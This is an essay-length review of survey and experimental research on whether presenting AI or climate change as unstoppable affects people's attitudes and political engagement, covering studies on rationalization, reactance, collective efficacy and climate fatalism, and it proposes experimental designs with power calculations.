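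Battiston and colleagues calculate that 3% of the population would amount to 6.8 million signatures in the United States, 3.3 million in Germany and 1.8 million in Italy. These figures are optimistic, because very few citizens will ever be in the same position as the people who signed. They had just taken a survey about AI and had then received a link to a petition they had chosen.

A more serious limitation is that nobody knows whether the statements affected real signing. The researchers could count how many people in each group clicked on the link, but they couldn't match signatures on Change.org to the statements people had read. If the optimistic statement reduced real signing by the same proportion as it reduced willingness to sign (about 7%), the share who signed would fall from 3% to 2.8%, or by five or six signatures among the 2,773 people who read it. A survey of this size couldn't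 detect so small a change.

Who is discouraged matters for the fatalism hypothesis. If telling people that AI is unstoppable only leads those who would not have acted anyway to answer no instead of yes in a survey, politicians will not notice. They would notice if it discouraged the few people who organize meetings and call officials. An average over thousands of survey respondents is weak evidence about those few, who may be harder to discourage than most people or may take the message most seriously.

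### Forecasts of when AI will arrive

In a study published in *The Journal of Politics*, Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang came closer to manipulating what people expect of AI. They surveyed 2,440 US adults in March 2024, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). Three randomly chosen groups read that experts predicted machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses. The date given was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. A control group read no date.

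Respondents then estimated when their own and other people's jobs would be automated, rated how worried they were, and said whether they supported policies such as limits on automation, retraining for workers and a universal basic income. Menon and Zhang combined the results for the three forecasts and found that reading one made people slightly more worried about losing work to technology but barely changed their support for the policies.

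Surprisingly, only the forecast for 2060 significantly increased worry by itself. Menon and Zhang suggest that people found it more believable than a claim that AI would take their jobs within two years. That could be right, but the result could also be due to chance. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, and two groups of that size could differ by up to five or six percentage points by chance on a yes-or-no question. One forecast's effect can therefore be statistically significant and another's not, even when the two effects are nearly the same.

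Menon and Zhang conclude that making a threat seem closer doesn't necessarily mobilize support for regulation or safety nets. This counts against some campaigners' hope that short timelines will spur people to act. There was also no sign of fatalism, since people who read that job-threatening AI was coming didn't become less supportive of limits on automation.

The second point is weaker than it looks, because the forecasts changed respondents' own estimates only slightly. Menon and Zhang describe the public's expectations as stubborn. An experiment can show little about the effects of a belief unless it first changes that belief. Policy views may have stayed the same because expecting AI sooner makes no difference to people, or only because very few respondents came to expect it sooner.

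People can also accept a forecast of when AI will arrive and still think it could be prevented. Menon and Zhang measured worry and support for policies, not political engagement. If Battiston and colleagues are right that support and willingness to act can move in opposite directions, willingness to act could change even when support doesn't.

### Messages that change support for rules

Support for rules has shifted more readily in experiments that vary what AI does than in those that vary when it arrives. *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) describes a spring 2024 survey in 11 countries in which respondents considered different scenarios for AI at work. Support for strict regulation was highest when firms cut jobs without making extra profit, and much lower when AI also created new jobs. This was true across the political spectrum, including among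 radical-right voters.

Good news about AI seems to reduce support for regulation in other areas too. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed a representative sample of 2,142 Americans either positive or negative accounts of AI's effect on the environment. The positive accounts made people more optimistic and less supportive of regulation. Battiston and colleagues' optimistic statement similarly reduced demand for intervention.

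*Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* grouped respondents by how they thought AI affects the economy. The largest group, at 37.5%, believed that AI replaces workers and expected mostly harm, including lower wages and fewer jobs. Another 33.5% thought AI would complement workers' skills and benefit firms and consumers. The group that expected harm favoured policies that preserve existing jobs and slow the adoption of AI, such as taxing and regulating it. This result is a correlation, but it agrees with the experiments.

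Together with Granulo and colleagues' findings, this raises the possibility that warning people AI will destroy jobs increases support for slowing AI but makes people less willing to do anything about it. The second effect may be avoidable, since Battiston and colleagues' pessimistic statement increased demand for intervention without measurably reducing willingness to sign. But no experiment has yet measured both effects using warnings with and without a promise of action.

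Researchers often measure only attitudes because doing so is cheap. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues' *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021) tested how written messages and pictures affected support for developing, funding and banning AI. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes interviews, group discussions and experimental surveys that compare ways of presenting the subject. A project like that would be well suited to measuring what people do as well as what they think.

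### A direct test of inevitability

There is no known experiment in which researchers told some people that AI is unstoppable, told others that people have a choice about it, and compared what the two groups did. Such an experiment would be simple and moderately expensive, so someone may well have run one that got little notice. Until one is found, claims that talk of inevitability weakens or strengthens political engagement with AI are guesses by analogy.

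A good test would need at least three texts describing the same companies and technology. One would add that nobody can prevent advanced AI from being built, another would add that governments could prevent it if their citizens insisted, and the third would add nothing on the subject. Comparing each of the first two texts with the third would show which one had an effect, whereas in Granulo and colleagues' experiments, a difference between two groups could come from what either group read. For instance, if people already assume that AI is unstoppable, the first text may have no effect while the second makes them noticeably more active.

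Half of each group should also read that advanced AI will be good for ordinary people, and the other half that it will be bad. Otherwise, participants may assume that "unstoppable" AI will be bad, and a researcher could mistake their pessimism about its effects for a belief that they can't change the outcome. Comparing the resulting six groups can show whether calling AI inevitable discourages people in both cases or only when they are told it will be bad.

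The researchers would first ask whether the texts had changed respondents' beliefs about whether anyone could stop AI. Menon and Zhang's study shows why this matters. The researchers would then measure political efficacy, including whether respondents think a group of people like them could influence AI policy. It would also help to ask how favourably respondents view AI, since people who read that something is certain may persuade themselves to like it (rationalization) or oppose it more strongly (reactance).

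The measured effect of a message can depend on which political actions the experiment offers. If the only petition asks the government to halt AI development, someone who has just become convinced that nobody can halt it will probably not sign, and the researcher will record a loss of engagement. But that person might gladly have signed a petition for strict safety tests. Offering both petitions would help researchers tell whether people have lost hope or changed their aim. The fatalism hypothesis predicts fewer signatures in total, while its rival predicts that people will switch from halting AI to regulating it and perhaps sign in larger numbers.

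Each respondent should receive a personal link, so that the researchers can match real signatures, or messages to a member of Congress, to the text that person read. They would need a large sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from a share $p_1$ to a share $p_2$ at the usual 5% level, each group needs roughly

$$n\approx\frac{7.84\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

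people. If 45% of people say they will sign and the text reduces this to 42%, about 4,300 people per group are enough. If 3% really sign and the text reduces this to 2%, about 3,800 are enough. But if real signing falls only from 3% to 2.8%, the researchers need about 110,000 people per group. A realistic study could therefore tell whether talk of inevitability removes a third of the people who act, but not whether it removes one in fifteen.

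Even a clear drop in signatures wouldn't prove that people signed less because they felt powerless, since the text might also have made them sad or bored. Researchers could test this by showing a random half of respondents a true story about a campaign that changed a technology law. The story should restore much of the loss if feeling powerless caused it, but should do little if people were only bored.

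Researchers could write the two main messages without deceiving anyone by basing one on OpenAI's pause in September 2026 and the other on its quick return to training.

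## Experiments on how people respond to what seems unavoidable

Psychologists have tested how people respond to outcomes that seem unavoidable, though not with AI. They told some people that an election result, a fee increase or a ban was certain or likely, told others something different, and compared how the groups felt about it. These experiments measured how much people liked an outcome, so they don't show whether anyone would act against it. Separate research on protest addresses that question.

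### Liking what seems likely

In *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002) tested rationalization, the tendency to like an outcome more because one expects it. In the week before the 2000 US presidential election, they gave each of 288 people at San Francisco airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University a forecast supposedly made by expert analysts. Different versions predicted that George W. Bush or Al Gore would win by four or eight points, or that they would tie. People then rated how desirable each man's presidency would be.

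Both Republicans and Democrats rated a candidate more highly when his victory seemed more likely. Republicans who read that Gore was ahead disliked him less than those who read that he was behind, and they liked Bush less. Democrats likewise rated Bush higher and Gore lower when Bush seemed more likely to win, although the rise in their ratings of Bush narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .07). People who supported neither party showed no such pattern.

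An election forecast also tells readers what other voters think, so some people may have followed the majority. To avoid this problem, Kay and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they told 203 Stanford students that the university's trustees saw a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of a change in tuition fees. The change was either an increase or a cut, and either very large or very small. The more likely a large change was, the more favourably students rated it, whether it was an increase or a cut. Likelihood did not affect their ratings of small changes.

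People therefore seem to rationalize only outcomes that matter to them. This may explain why the psychologists William and Claire McGuire found no rationalization in an earlier study. They asked students about events such as higher ticket prices for major sports matches, and few of the students may have cared about these events.

The fee experiment had twelve versions, with only about 17 students for each, so it gives a poor idea of the effect's size. The students may also have doubted the stated chances. When Kay and colleagues showed the same texts to a separate group, raising the stated chance from 20% to 80% raised the average likelihood rating only from 4.3 to 6.0 on a nine-point scale. A message that people fully believed might have a stronger effect. Rationalization softened students' opposition to a fee increase, but they still preferred a cut at every stated likelihood, and most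 would presumably still have voted against paying more.

### Certain bans and likely bans

Reactance is the opposite response, in which people value a freedom more because somebody threatens to take it away. In *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) proposed that people rationalize a restriction when it is certain and react against it when there is still a way out. Laurin explained in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Situations They’re Stuck With* that someone who can do nothing about a restriction is better off giving up. Someone with a chance of beating it, she said, benefits from wanting the forbidden thing more, because that motivates them to fight.

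In the first of two experiments, 76 undergraduates read that experts thought lower speed limits would make cities safer. One group read nothing else. Another read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely come into effect. The third group read that the law would come into effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. Compared with students who read nothing about a law, those who read that it was certain liked lower limits more (p = .04), and those who read that it was likely liked them less (p = .06). Both effects came from students who drove often.

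The second experiment, with 258 US residents, was about a ban on using a mobile phone while driving. Half the participants read about a ban in the United States and half about one in India. Participants who thought the US ban was certain said using a phone while driving mattered less to them. Those who thought officials might still reject it said it mattered more, whether the chance of rejection was reasonable or quite small. Neither effect appeared among those who read about India. This counts against a simpler explanation, that people assume a law is sensible when nobody seems to oppose it, because they could have assumed the same about an Indian law.

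These results are less secure than they look because the samples were small and several p-values were close to the usual 5% threshold. In the second experiment, Laurin and colleagues also seem to have tested differences between two groups with a statistic meant for comparing four. If their test values are otherwise right, two of the three comparisons between Americans who read about an American ban and the American control group would miss the threshold, at about p = .06 and p = .10. The comparisons between the American and Indian versions would still meet it.

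The two papers also conflict. Kay and colleagues found that students softened towards a fee increase when its chance rose to 80%, whereas Laurin and colleagues found that people became more opposed to a ban that was very likely. The choice of comparison group might explain this. Everyone in the study by Kay and colleagues had read about a possible change, while Laurin and colleagues compared people who had read about a ban with people who had read about no plan. Perhaps opposition jumps when people first hear of a plan and then declines as the plan becomes more certain. People in the phone experiment did react slightly less against the very likely ban than against the less likely one, but that difference was well within what chance could produce.

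People may rationalize a likely election result or fee increase but resist a likely ban, partly because only the ban takes away a freedom.

Laurin, Kay and colleagues (2013) later found, in *Response to restrictive policies*, that people reacted favourably to a restrictive policy when nothing drew their attention to the restriction, or when something did but they had little mental capacity to spare. Reactance therefore seems to require some thought, and people who hear about a restriction in passing may accept it more easily than people who study it.

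Laurin and colleagues acknowledge that some restrictions are too sudden or abhorrent to rationalize, such as a law under which the state arranged all marriages. They also suggest that their theory might help explain the uprisings in the Middle East at the time. On this account, people who think a regime is permanent come to accept it, but when they see similar regimes fall, they realize theirs could too and become angry enough to revolt. This is speculation, but it implies that one visible example of something supposedly unstoppable being stopped could change how people feel about it.

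### When the change takes effect

Laurin's later paper *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018) reports three field studies of real changes, one of them preregistered. According to the abstract, which Bownds (2018) reproduces, San Franciscans rationalized a ban on plastic water bottles more in the days just after it took effect than just before, as did Ontarians with a smoking ban and Americans with the presidency of Donald Trump.

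People's attitudes toward the bottle ban changed when it began, even though they could already be sure of it the day before. Laurin's results suggest that certainty alone is not enough, and that people rationalize a change partly in advance and partly when it becomes real. They might also have found the ban less annoying than they had feared, although they had only a few days to learn this.

For the bottle study, Laurin recruited residents through a Facebook page and surveyed only 29 the day before the ban and 50 the following week, according to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*. With groups that small, a shift in average opinion would have to be nearly half a standard deviation to be statistically significant. People who answered before the ban may also have differed from those who answered afterwards.

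Not every change wins people over. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* notes that American support for abortion rights rose in the year after the Supreme Court decided *Roe v. Wade*, but that opinion moved less after the court legalized same-sex marriage. Rationalization seems common, but nobody can safely assume it will occur on a particular issue.

### Whether people protest

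Becker and Tausch describe three especially influential explanations for why people protest: they have a grievance, they think acting together will work, or they identify with the group that has been wronged. The second, called collective efficacy, is the closest to doubting that an outcome is inevitable.

van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears (2008), in *Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action*, combined the results of earlier studies in a meta-analysis. They used 53 samples with 12,758 people for efficacy, and slightly more samples for injustice and for identity. A typical question about efficacy asked whether people thought that "together we can change" the problem. The average correlation with collective action was .34 for efficacy, .35 for injustice and .38 for identity, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

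To see what such a correlation $r$ means, suppose that efficacy and willingness to protest both follow a bell curve. The share of people with above-average efficacy who are also above average in willingness to protest is then

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

For $r=.34$ this is 61%, compared with 39% among people with below-average efficacy. People who believe that protest works are therefore considerably more likely to be willing to protest, but many who doubt it are willing too.

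Efficacy predicted what people did less well than what they said they would do, with average correlations of .25 for behaviour and .36 for intentions. A correlation of .25 would make the two shares 58% and 42%. The weaker correlation with behaviour fits the petition experiment described earlier, in which few of those who said they would sign did.

Van Zomeren and colleagues found the same average correlation, .36, in studies that could establish cause and effect and in those that could not. This is fairly good evidence that losing faith in collective action makes people less willing to take part in it, although the correlation in the second group could partly reflect people becoming more confident after they protest.

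A loss of efficacy can be offset, however. In 27 samples that measured all three motives, van Zomeren and colleagues estimated the separate contribution of each. If $A$ is collective action, $J$ the sense of injustice, $E$ efficacy and $I$ identity, all measured in standard deviations from the average, the estimates were

$$A = 0.28J + 0.28E + 0.21I$$

plus whatever the three motives leave unexplained. A fall of one standard deviation in efficacy would therefore reduce action by 0.28, but an equal rise in the sense of injustice would cancel this out. People who learn that a company or government will impose something on them whatever they say may well feel both more powerless and more wronged. In that case their willingness to protest might hardly change.

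Efficacy also seems to predict protest less well for long-standing disadvantages, such as those of ethnic minorities (average correlation .25), than for new and specific ones, such as a fee increase (.39). Identity predicted protest about equally well in both cases, which suggests that people keep fighting entrenched problems partly because they identify with the affected group rather than because they expect to win. But the difference for efficacy became uncertain when van Zomeren and colleagues allowed for the type of group and the research method, so it may not be real.

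Researchers have since proposed adding moral conviction to the model, because it can bring people who aren't disadvantaged themselves into a movement. Later work also suggests that efficacy leads to action only when people have hope.

### Radical action

Most of the studies in the meta-analysis concerned moderate protest. In *Explaining Radical Group Behaviour*, Tausch, Becker and colleagues (2011) argued that low efficacy can encourage extreme action, because a group that has no influence through ordinary politics has little to lose by breaking the rules and may hope to provoke its opponents or win outside attention. They cite an earlier experiment in which people in a disadvantaged group chose rule-breaking action when they had no way at all of moving into the advantaged group.

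Tausch and colleagues tested the idea in surveys of German students, Indian Muslims and British Muslims. The 332 German students said how likely they were to take part in various kinds of protest that students had already used against tuition fees. Those who thought students could win were more willing to demonstrate or write flyers, and perhaps slightly more willing to block roads and buildings, but less willing to throw stones or set fires. Across the three surveys, believing that the group could succeed generally went with more conventional action and less extreme action.

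The link between low efficacy and violence was tiny among the German students. For each point lower a student scored on the seven-point efficacy scale, willingness to join ordinary protests fell by 0.36 points, while the coefficient for violence was only 0.02. Nearly all the students said they were very unlikely to use violence. A belief that protest is useless would therefore mostly reduce protest, with a small risk that a few people become more extreme.

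The surveys also can't show whether low efficacy leads people to favour violence or the reverse. Later findings are mixed, since people who justified radical action after one court ruling also saw their group as more effective. Among the German students, contempt for supporters of fees also predicted violence, so low efficacy is at most part of the explanation.

### What each account predicts

The table applies each account to an outcome that people dislike and care about. "Certain" means they think nobody can prevent it, "likely" means they expect it but see some chance of stopping it, and "open" means they think it could go either way. The entries are inferences from the studies, and some go beyond what the researchers tested.

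| Account | Seems certain | Seems likely | Seems open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationalization rises with likelihood (Kay and colleagues) | Approval highest, little reason to resist | Approval somewhat higher | Approval at its lowest of the three |
| Reactance until the outcome is certain (Laurin and colleagues) | Approval rises, resistance fades | Approval falls, resistance grows | Much the same as when it seems likely |
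| Rationalization when the change takes effect (*Inaugurating Rationalization*) | Some approval now, more when it happens | Less approval until it happens | No clear prediction |
| Efficacy drives protest (van Zomeren and colleagues) | Withdrawal, even if people still disapprove | Protest by those who think their group can win | Most protest, if people also feel wronged |
| Low efficacy drives radical action (Tausch and colleagues) | Less ordinary protest, radical action by a few | Mostly ordinary protest | Mostly ordinary protest |

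When an outcome seems certain, people may stop protesting because they rationalize it and so mind it less, or because they feel powerless to change it. Those who feel powerless may mind as much as ever, and could return quickly if someone showed them that protest works. Researchers can't tell the two groups apart by counting protesters, so they also have to ask people how they feel about the outcome.

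All the predictions about withdrawal also assume that people have nothing left to argue about, such as the size of a fee increase.

### Support for slowing AI

If people rationalize what seems unavoidable, those who become convinced that advanced AI is coming should dislike it less. Most Americans nevertheless want AI slowed, which suggests either that they don't think it is certain or that rationalization is weak here. The first explanation is plausible because people who expect advanced AI may still see a chance of stopping it, and Laurin and colleagues' results imply that even a slim chance can strengthen opposition. There are also good reasons to expect a weak effect. The Stanford students still disliked a fee increase that they thought likely, many people may not yet feel that superhuman AI will affect them, and it has not arrived, whereas the bottle ban had taken effect. People can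 also come to like AI more and still want companies to develop it slowly. High support for slowing AI is therefore only weak evidence against rationalization.

Researchers could get better evidence by surveying the same people several times over a year or two, asking how likely they think advanced AI is, whether they think anyone could prevent it, how they feel about it and whether they want it slowed. If Kay and colleagues are right, people's dislike of AI should fall steadily as they come to think it more likely. If Laurin and colleagues are right, dislike should stay high or grow until people become sure that nobody can prevent AI, and only then fall. If dislike doesn't fall even then, rationalization has little effect on how people feel about AI.

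A single survey could easily mislead, because people also tend to expect what they want. Kay and colleagues cite a study of the 1980 US presidential election in which expecting a candidate to win and preferring him had an average correlation of .51. AI enthusiasts might expect advanced AI because they look forward to it. Surveying the same people repeatedly would help show whether their expectations or their preferences changed first. Asking them each time what they had done about AI would show whether those who became sure advanced AI was coming also stopped acting on the issue.

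## What research on climate fatalism shows

Climate researchers have studied more directly than anyone working on AI whether people do less about a problem when they think nobody can stop it. Mayer and Smith (2019), in *Unstoppable climate change?*, suggest that public warnings have achieved too little partly because people need to feel capable of solving a problem. On their account, people can worry a great deal about climate change and still do nothing because they think it is unstoppable. They used two cross-national surveys covering more than 50,000 people in 48 nations to examine behaviour change and willingness to pay to address climate change. Both outcomes bear only indirectly on political engagement, since someone can cycle to work and accept a higher electricity bill without ever contacting an official.

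### Doubting that people will act and doubting that they can

Some kinds of pessimism seem to go with more political action. Undark's *The Upside of Climate Pessimism* (2024) describes a study of Americans who believed that climate change is happening. The researchers distinguished "constructive" doubt, the belief that others are unwilling to act, from "fatalistic" doubt, the belief that nothing humans do can affect the climate.

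In April 2013 the researchers asked 674 people who accepted that global warming was happening what, if anything, made them doubt that anyone could reduce it. The most common answers were that people don't care enough or have other priorities (25%) and that people or companies are greedy (18%). 10% said the matter was in the hands of God or nature, and 6% said it was too late. So only about one answer in six was strictly fatalistic, and most of the others were complaints about how people behave.

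That December the researchers turned these answers into survey statements, put them to another sample and analysed responses from 1,310 people. They also asked about hope, which they divided in a similar way. People with constructive hope expected humanity to solve the problem, while those with "false" hope expected nature or technology to solve it for them. The table shows how each belief was related to support for climate policies and to willingness to take political action, such as signing a petition or writing to an official. Each figure is the change in support or willingness, in standard deviations, associated with a rise of one standard deviation in that belief, holding the other three constant.

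| Belief | Example | Policy support | Willingness to take political action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructive hope | Humanity will rise to the occasion | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Constructive doubt | Most people are unwilling to take action themselves | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| False hope | Nature will take care of it | −0.25 | −0.23 |
| Fatalistic doubt | You can't fight Mother Nature | −0.25 | −0.29 |

The link between fatalistic doubt and political action was the strongest in the table but still modest. It was 0.29 standard deviations, or about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale for willingness to act. People with constructive doubt were slightly more willing to act than those without it.

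Hope and constructive doubt also seemed to work together. If $D$ is a person's constructive doubt, in standard deviations from the average, the link between constructive hope and willingness to act was roughly

$$0.15+0.12D$$

The link between hope and political action was 0.27 for people whose doubt was one standard deviation above average and 0.03 for those one standard deviation below. Hope was therefore linked to political action mainly among people who also thought others were doing too little. This makes sense, because someone who expects everybody else to solve the problem has little reason to help.

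These results are weaker evidence about despair than they appear. One of the fatalistic statements was that it's already too late to do anything, but another was that humans can't affect the climate because nobody can fight Mother Nature. Someone who thinks the climate changes by itself could agree with the second without feeling any despair. People who scored high on fatalistic doubt also tended to score high on false hope (a correlation of .64), so many of them apparently thought both that humans could do nothing and that there was no need to worry. Their reluctance to support climate policies may come from thinking that humans aren't responsible for climate change.

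The question about political action probably also overstated how much people would do in practice. The researchers asked what people would do if someone they liked and respected asked them to, and most people never receive such a request.

### Frightened, powerless or fatalistic

Surveys of young people often appear in discussions of climate doom, although most of their questions are about fear. *Hope and Fear*, a paper on adolescents in California, cites a 2021 survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. In that survey, 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, 75% found the future frightening and 39% were hesitant to have children. The paper also cites a 2023 survey in which 85% of young American adults were worried about climate change and 38% said their feelings about it were harming their daily lives.

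People can fear the future because they think nobody can change it, or because they think somebody could but won't. According to *Climate change hopefulness, anxiety, and behavioral intentions among adolescents*, intense anxiety can sometimes paralyse people, but research increasingly finds that climate anxiety often prompts them to get involved.

Feeling powerless is close to fatalism, but the two can differ. In *Estimating the impacts of climate distress amongst an Australian youth population*, 71.5% of the young Australians surveyed didn't believe that their own actions were making a difference to climate change, and 66% didn't believe that other people took their opinions on it seriously. "Powerless" was among the strongest feelings they reported, behind only "concerned" and "worried", but "hopeless" was among those they reported least. Many of them seem to have thought that they could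 do little themselves, but not that the situation was hopeless.

Fatalism also seems to be more common in some times and places than in others. *Investigating perspectives and emotions on climate change among children and adolescents* reports interviews with young people in the Galápagos Islands, who often made fatalistic statements and expressed frustration at being helpless. The paper contrasts this with a 2009 survey of 350 young people in Sweden, in which adolescents and young adults rarely expressed such feelings and 70% of children worried little or not at all. The studies were thirteen years apart, and people may say more in an interview than on a questionnaire, so location may not explain the whole difference.

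### Whether fatalism causes inaction

A survey that finds fatalists do less about climate change can't show that fatalism is the reason. People who do nothing may adopt fatalism afterwards as an excuse, which psychologists call moral disengagement, because believing that action wouldn't have helped is more comfortable than admitting they didn't make the effort.

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 worried people take some political action, and that fatalism has no effect on who acts. Later, 30% of the inactive people justify themselves by saying that action is pointless, and 10% of the active people come to think so for other reasons. A pollster would then find 240 fatalists, of whom 30 (12.5%) had acted, and 760 other people, of whom 270 (35.5%) had acted. Fatalism would falsely appear to have cut political action by almost two-thirds.

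Government inaction can also make people fatalistic. In the ten-country survey, young people's distress correlated with thinking their government had responded inadequately and with feeling betrayed, according to *International Conference on Population and Development (ICPD) Programme of Action*. *‘There’s no helpline’*, a study of mental health services for young people, quotes people from partner organizations who linked young people's hopelessness to mistrust of governments and to not feeling heard. One of them thought this might explain why young people "think that voting may not make much of a difference". On this account, seeing politics fail makes people both more fatalistic and less inclined to vote.

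Finally, something else, such as a dislike of regulation, might lead people both to oppose climate policies and to believe that they wouldn't work.

Repeated surveys of the same people, suggested earlier for AI, could help researchers tell these explanations apart. If $F$ is fatalism and $A$ is political action, and the numbers mark the first and second surveys, they could estimate

$$A_2=a+bA_1+cF_1$$

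$$F_2=d+eF_1+gA_1$$

If fatalism reduces action, $c$ should be negative, because fatalists would become less active than others who started out equally active. If people become fatalistic to excuse their inaction, $g$ should be negative. Both could be true. This method can't rule out a third cause that affects people between the two surveys, such as an election.

In a survey reported in *Learned helplessness moderates the relationship between environmental concern and behavior*, Landry, Gifford and colleagues (2018) found that how closely people's behaviour matched their concern for the environment depended on how helpless they felt. The term "learned helplessness" comes from experiments in which dogs that couldn't control electric shocks eventually stopped trying to escape them. The survey doesn't settle the cause, but it can show who is affected. If helplessness matters mainly among people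 who are already concerned, a population-wide average will understate its effect on the people most likely to join a campaign.

### Saving energy and planting trees

Salomon, Preston and Tannenbaum (2017), in *Climate Change Helplessness and the (De)moralization of Individual Energy Behavior*, experimentally changed people's sense of control. One group read that individual actions, such as turning down the heating, are difficult and have almost no impact on global emissions. Another group read that such actions are easy and greatly reduce a person's own emissions. Both claims about impact can be true, because a large cut in one person's emissions barely changes the global total. Neither group read that climate change is unstoppable.

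In the first of these experiments, Salomon and colleagues analysed answers from 436 of the 452 Americans they recruited, after exclusions. People who had read the discouraging text rated the effectiveness of individual action at 3.37 out of 7, compared with 4.96 among those who had read the encouraging one. Their intentions to save energy were also weaker, at 4.48 compared with 4.85, a gap of 0.31 standard deviations. With a gap of that size, a random person from the encouraging group would have stronger intentions than a random person from the discouraging group about 59% of the time.

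Salomon and colleagues think morality explains much of this. People who read that their actions hardly matter were less inclined to see wasting energy as wrong, since it no longer seemed to harm anyone. However, the text they read also described saving energy as difficult, which alone could have discouraged them.

A further experiment with 296 people included a group that read neither message, and 221 people returned about a week later. Salomon and colleagues measured the effects with Somers' $d$. For two people who read different texts, this is the chance that the one with the more encouraging text scores higher, minus the chance that this person scores lower. For energy saved during the week, it was .15, which means that if there were no ties, the person with the more encouraging text would have reported saving more about 57% of the time. The discouraging text seemed to account for most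 of the effect.

This result is less secure than the one on intentions. People reported their own energy use, and the questions didn't measure a single habit very consistently. The groups' intentions no longer differed after a week, which makes the difference in their reported behaviour odd. Salomon and colleagues take this mismatch as a sign that people weren't simply giving the answers the text implied, but the behaviour result may also have been significant by chance, since the study tested several measures.

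Researchers have since found that household behaviour is hard to change with messages. Salomon and colleagues had suggested showing people the impact of particular actions, such as how much carbon they save by taking a train. Another team compared many approaches in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* and found that feedback on people's carbon footprints did not change their behaviour, although other messages worked better.

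*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest test of climate messages. In it, 59,440 people in 63 countries were given either a passage from *Great Expectations*, as a control, or one of eleven texts and exercises about climate change. Everyone could then search pages of numbers for those that met a rule, and the researchers paid for one tree for each page completed, up to eight. None of the eleven led people to plant more trees than the control group, and several led them to plant fewer.

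In one experiment, people planted fewer trees after reading a gloomy text about how quickly the climate is changing and what "terrors" might follow. Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that vivid descriptions of the danger may have made planting a tree seem futile, which would be a form of fatalism. But people also planted fewer trees after an appeal to work together and after writing a letter to a child who would read it in 2055, neither of which was meant to make anyone despair. The interventions that reduced planting also took the longest, so people may have run out of patience. Some of the reductions remained when Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, but the adjustment is imperfect because people partly chose how long they took. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that gloomy messages make people give up.

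Optimistic messages may also reduce effort by making people complacent. Hornsey and Fielding (2016) suggested that this could happen if such messages lower people's distress and sense of risk. Campaigners who want to prevent despair may therefore do better to describe efforts under way than progress already made.

### Support for climate policy

Salomon and colleagues' discouraging text made people less willing to save energy themselves but didn't noticeably change how many climate policies they supported. The seven policies included tax credits for electric cars and a fee for plastic bags. In the experiment with 436 people, the groups differed by 0.03 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.16 to 0.22), so the text might have reduced support by up to about a fifth of a standard deviation, but a large effect is unlikely. In the other experiment the difference was slightly larger but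 not statistically significant, and it had almost vanished a week later.

One would expect this if people reason sensibly. Someone who learns that her own thermostat makes no difference to the climate has no reason to oppose a law that would change millions of thermostats, and if anything has more reason to support it.

The gloomy text had a mixed effect on policy support in the 63-country experiment. It reduced support among people whose initial belief in climate change was below about 65 on a scale from 0 to 100. Average belief was 85.7, so few people were that doubtful. Vlasceanu and colleagues estimated most people's initial belief from other information instead of measuring it, so the exact level at which the text stopped reducing support is uncertain. People who aren't convinced that a danger is real may also react badly to an alarming text because they find it manipulative, which has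 little to do with fatalism.

An earlier and much-cited explanation, from Feinberg and Willer's *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), is that warnings of disaster threaten some people's belief that the world is just and orderly, and that they protect this belief by doubting global warming. Among people who believed strongly in a just world, dire messages increased scepticism when they offered no solution and reduced it when they offered one. This denial differs from fatalism, in which people accept the danger but think nothing can be done about it, though both may lead to inaction.

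Feinberg and Willer's samples were small. The first experiment had 97 Berkeley students, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*. According to Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*, the other had 45 people recruited online, half of whom unscrambled sentences suggesting that justice prevails and half sentences suggesting that it often doesn't. With 22 or 23 people in each group, a difference has to be at least about 0.6 standard deviations to be statistically significant, roughly twice the effect that Salomon and colleagues found on intentions.

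Feinberg and Willer later helped plan a replication. Willer, Abeles and colleagues (2021), in *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*, acknowledged that the original experiments were too small and proposed new ones with 6,860 people in total. Until experiments of that size have results, the claim that dire warnings backfire deserves little weight.

In the preprint *A Registered Report Megastudy on the Persuasiveness of the Most-Cited Climate Messages*, Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues retested three other highly cited messaging strategies on 3,216 people and found limited evidence that they persuade anyone. They then tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans, and six significantly affected more than one outcome. Messages can therefore change opinions about climate change, but small, well-known studies are a poor guide to which ones will.

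In the 63-country experiment, people supported climate policies more after reading about successful collective action. They read that people can still limit climate change if they come together and demand change, with examples such as the recovery of the ozone layer and protests in the American Midwest that led governors to build a network of car chargers. This message is nearly the opposite of a fatalistic one. The increase in support was small and occurred mainly among people who already believed in climate change at least moderately. Even the most effective of the eleven interventions, the letter to a future generation, raised support by only 2.6 points out of 100.

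### Political action

The evidence on climate fatalism is thinnest for political action. In the 2013 American survey, people with fatalistic doubt were less willing to sign petitions and contact officials, but the excuses and disappointments described above could easily produce that correlation. Salomon and colleagues didn't measure political action. Neither did Vlasceanu and colleagues, who recommend future research on activism and civic participation.

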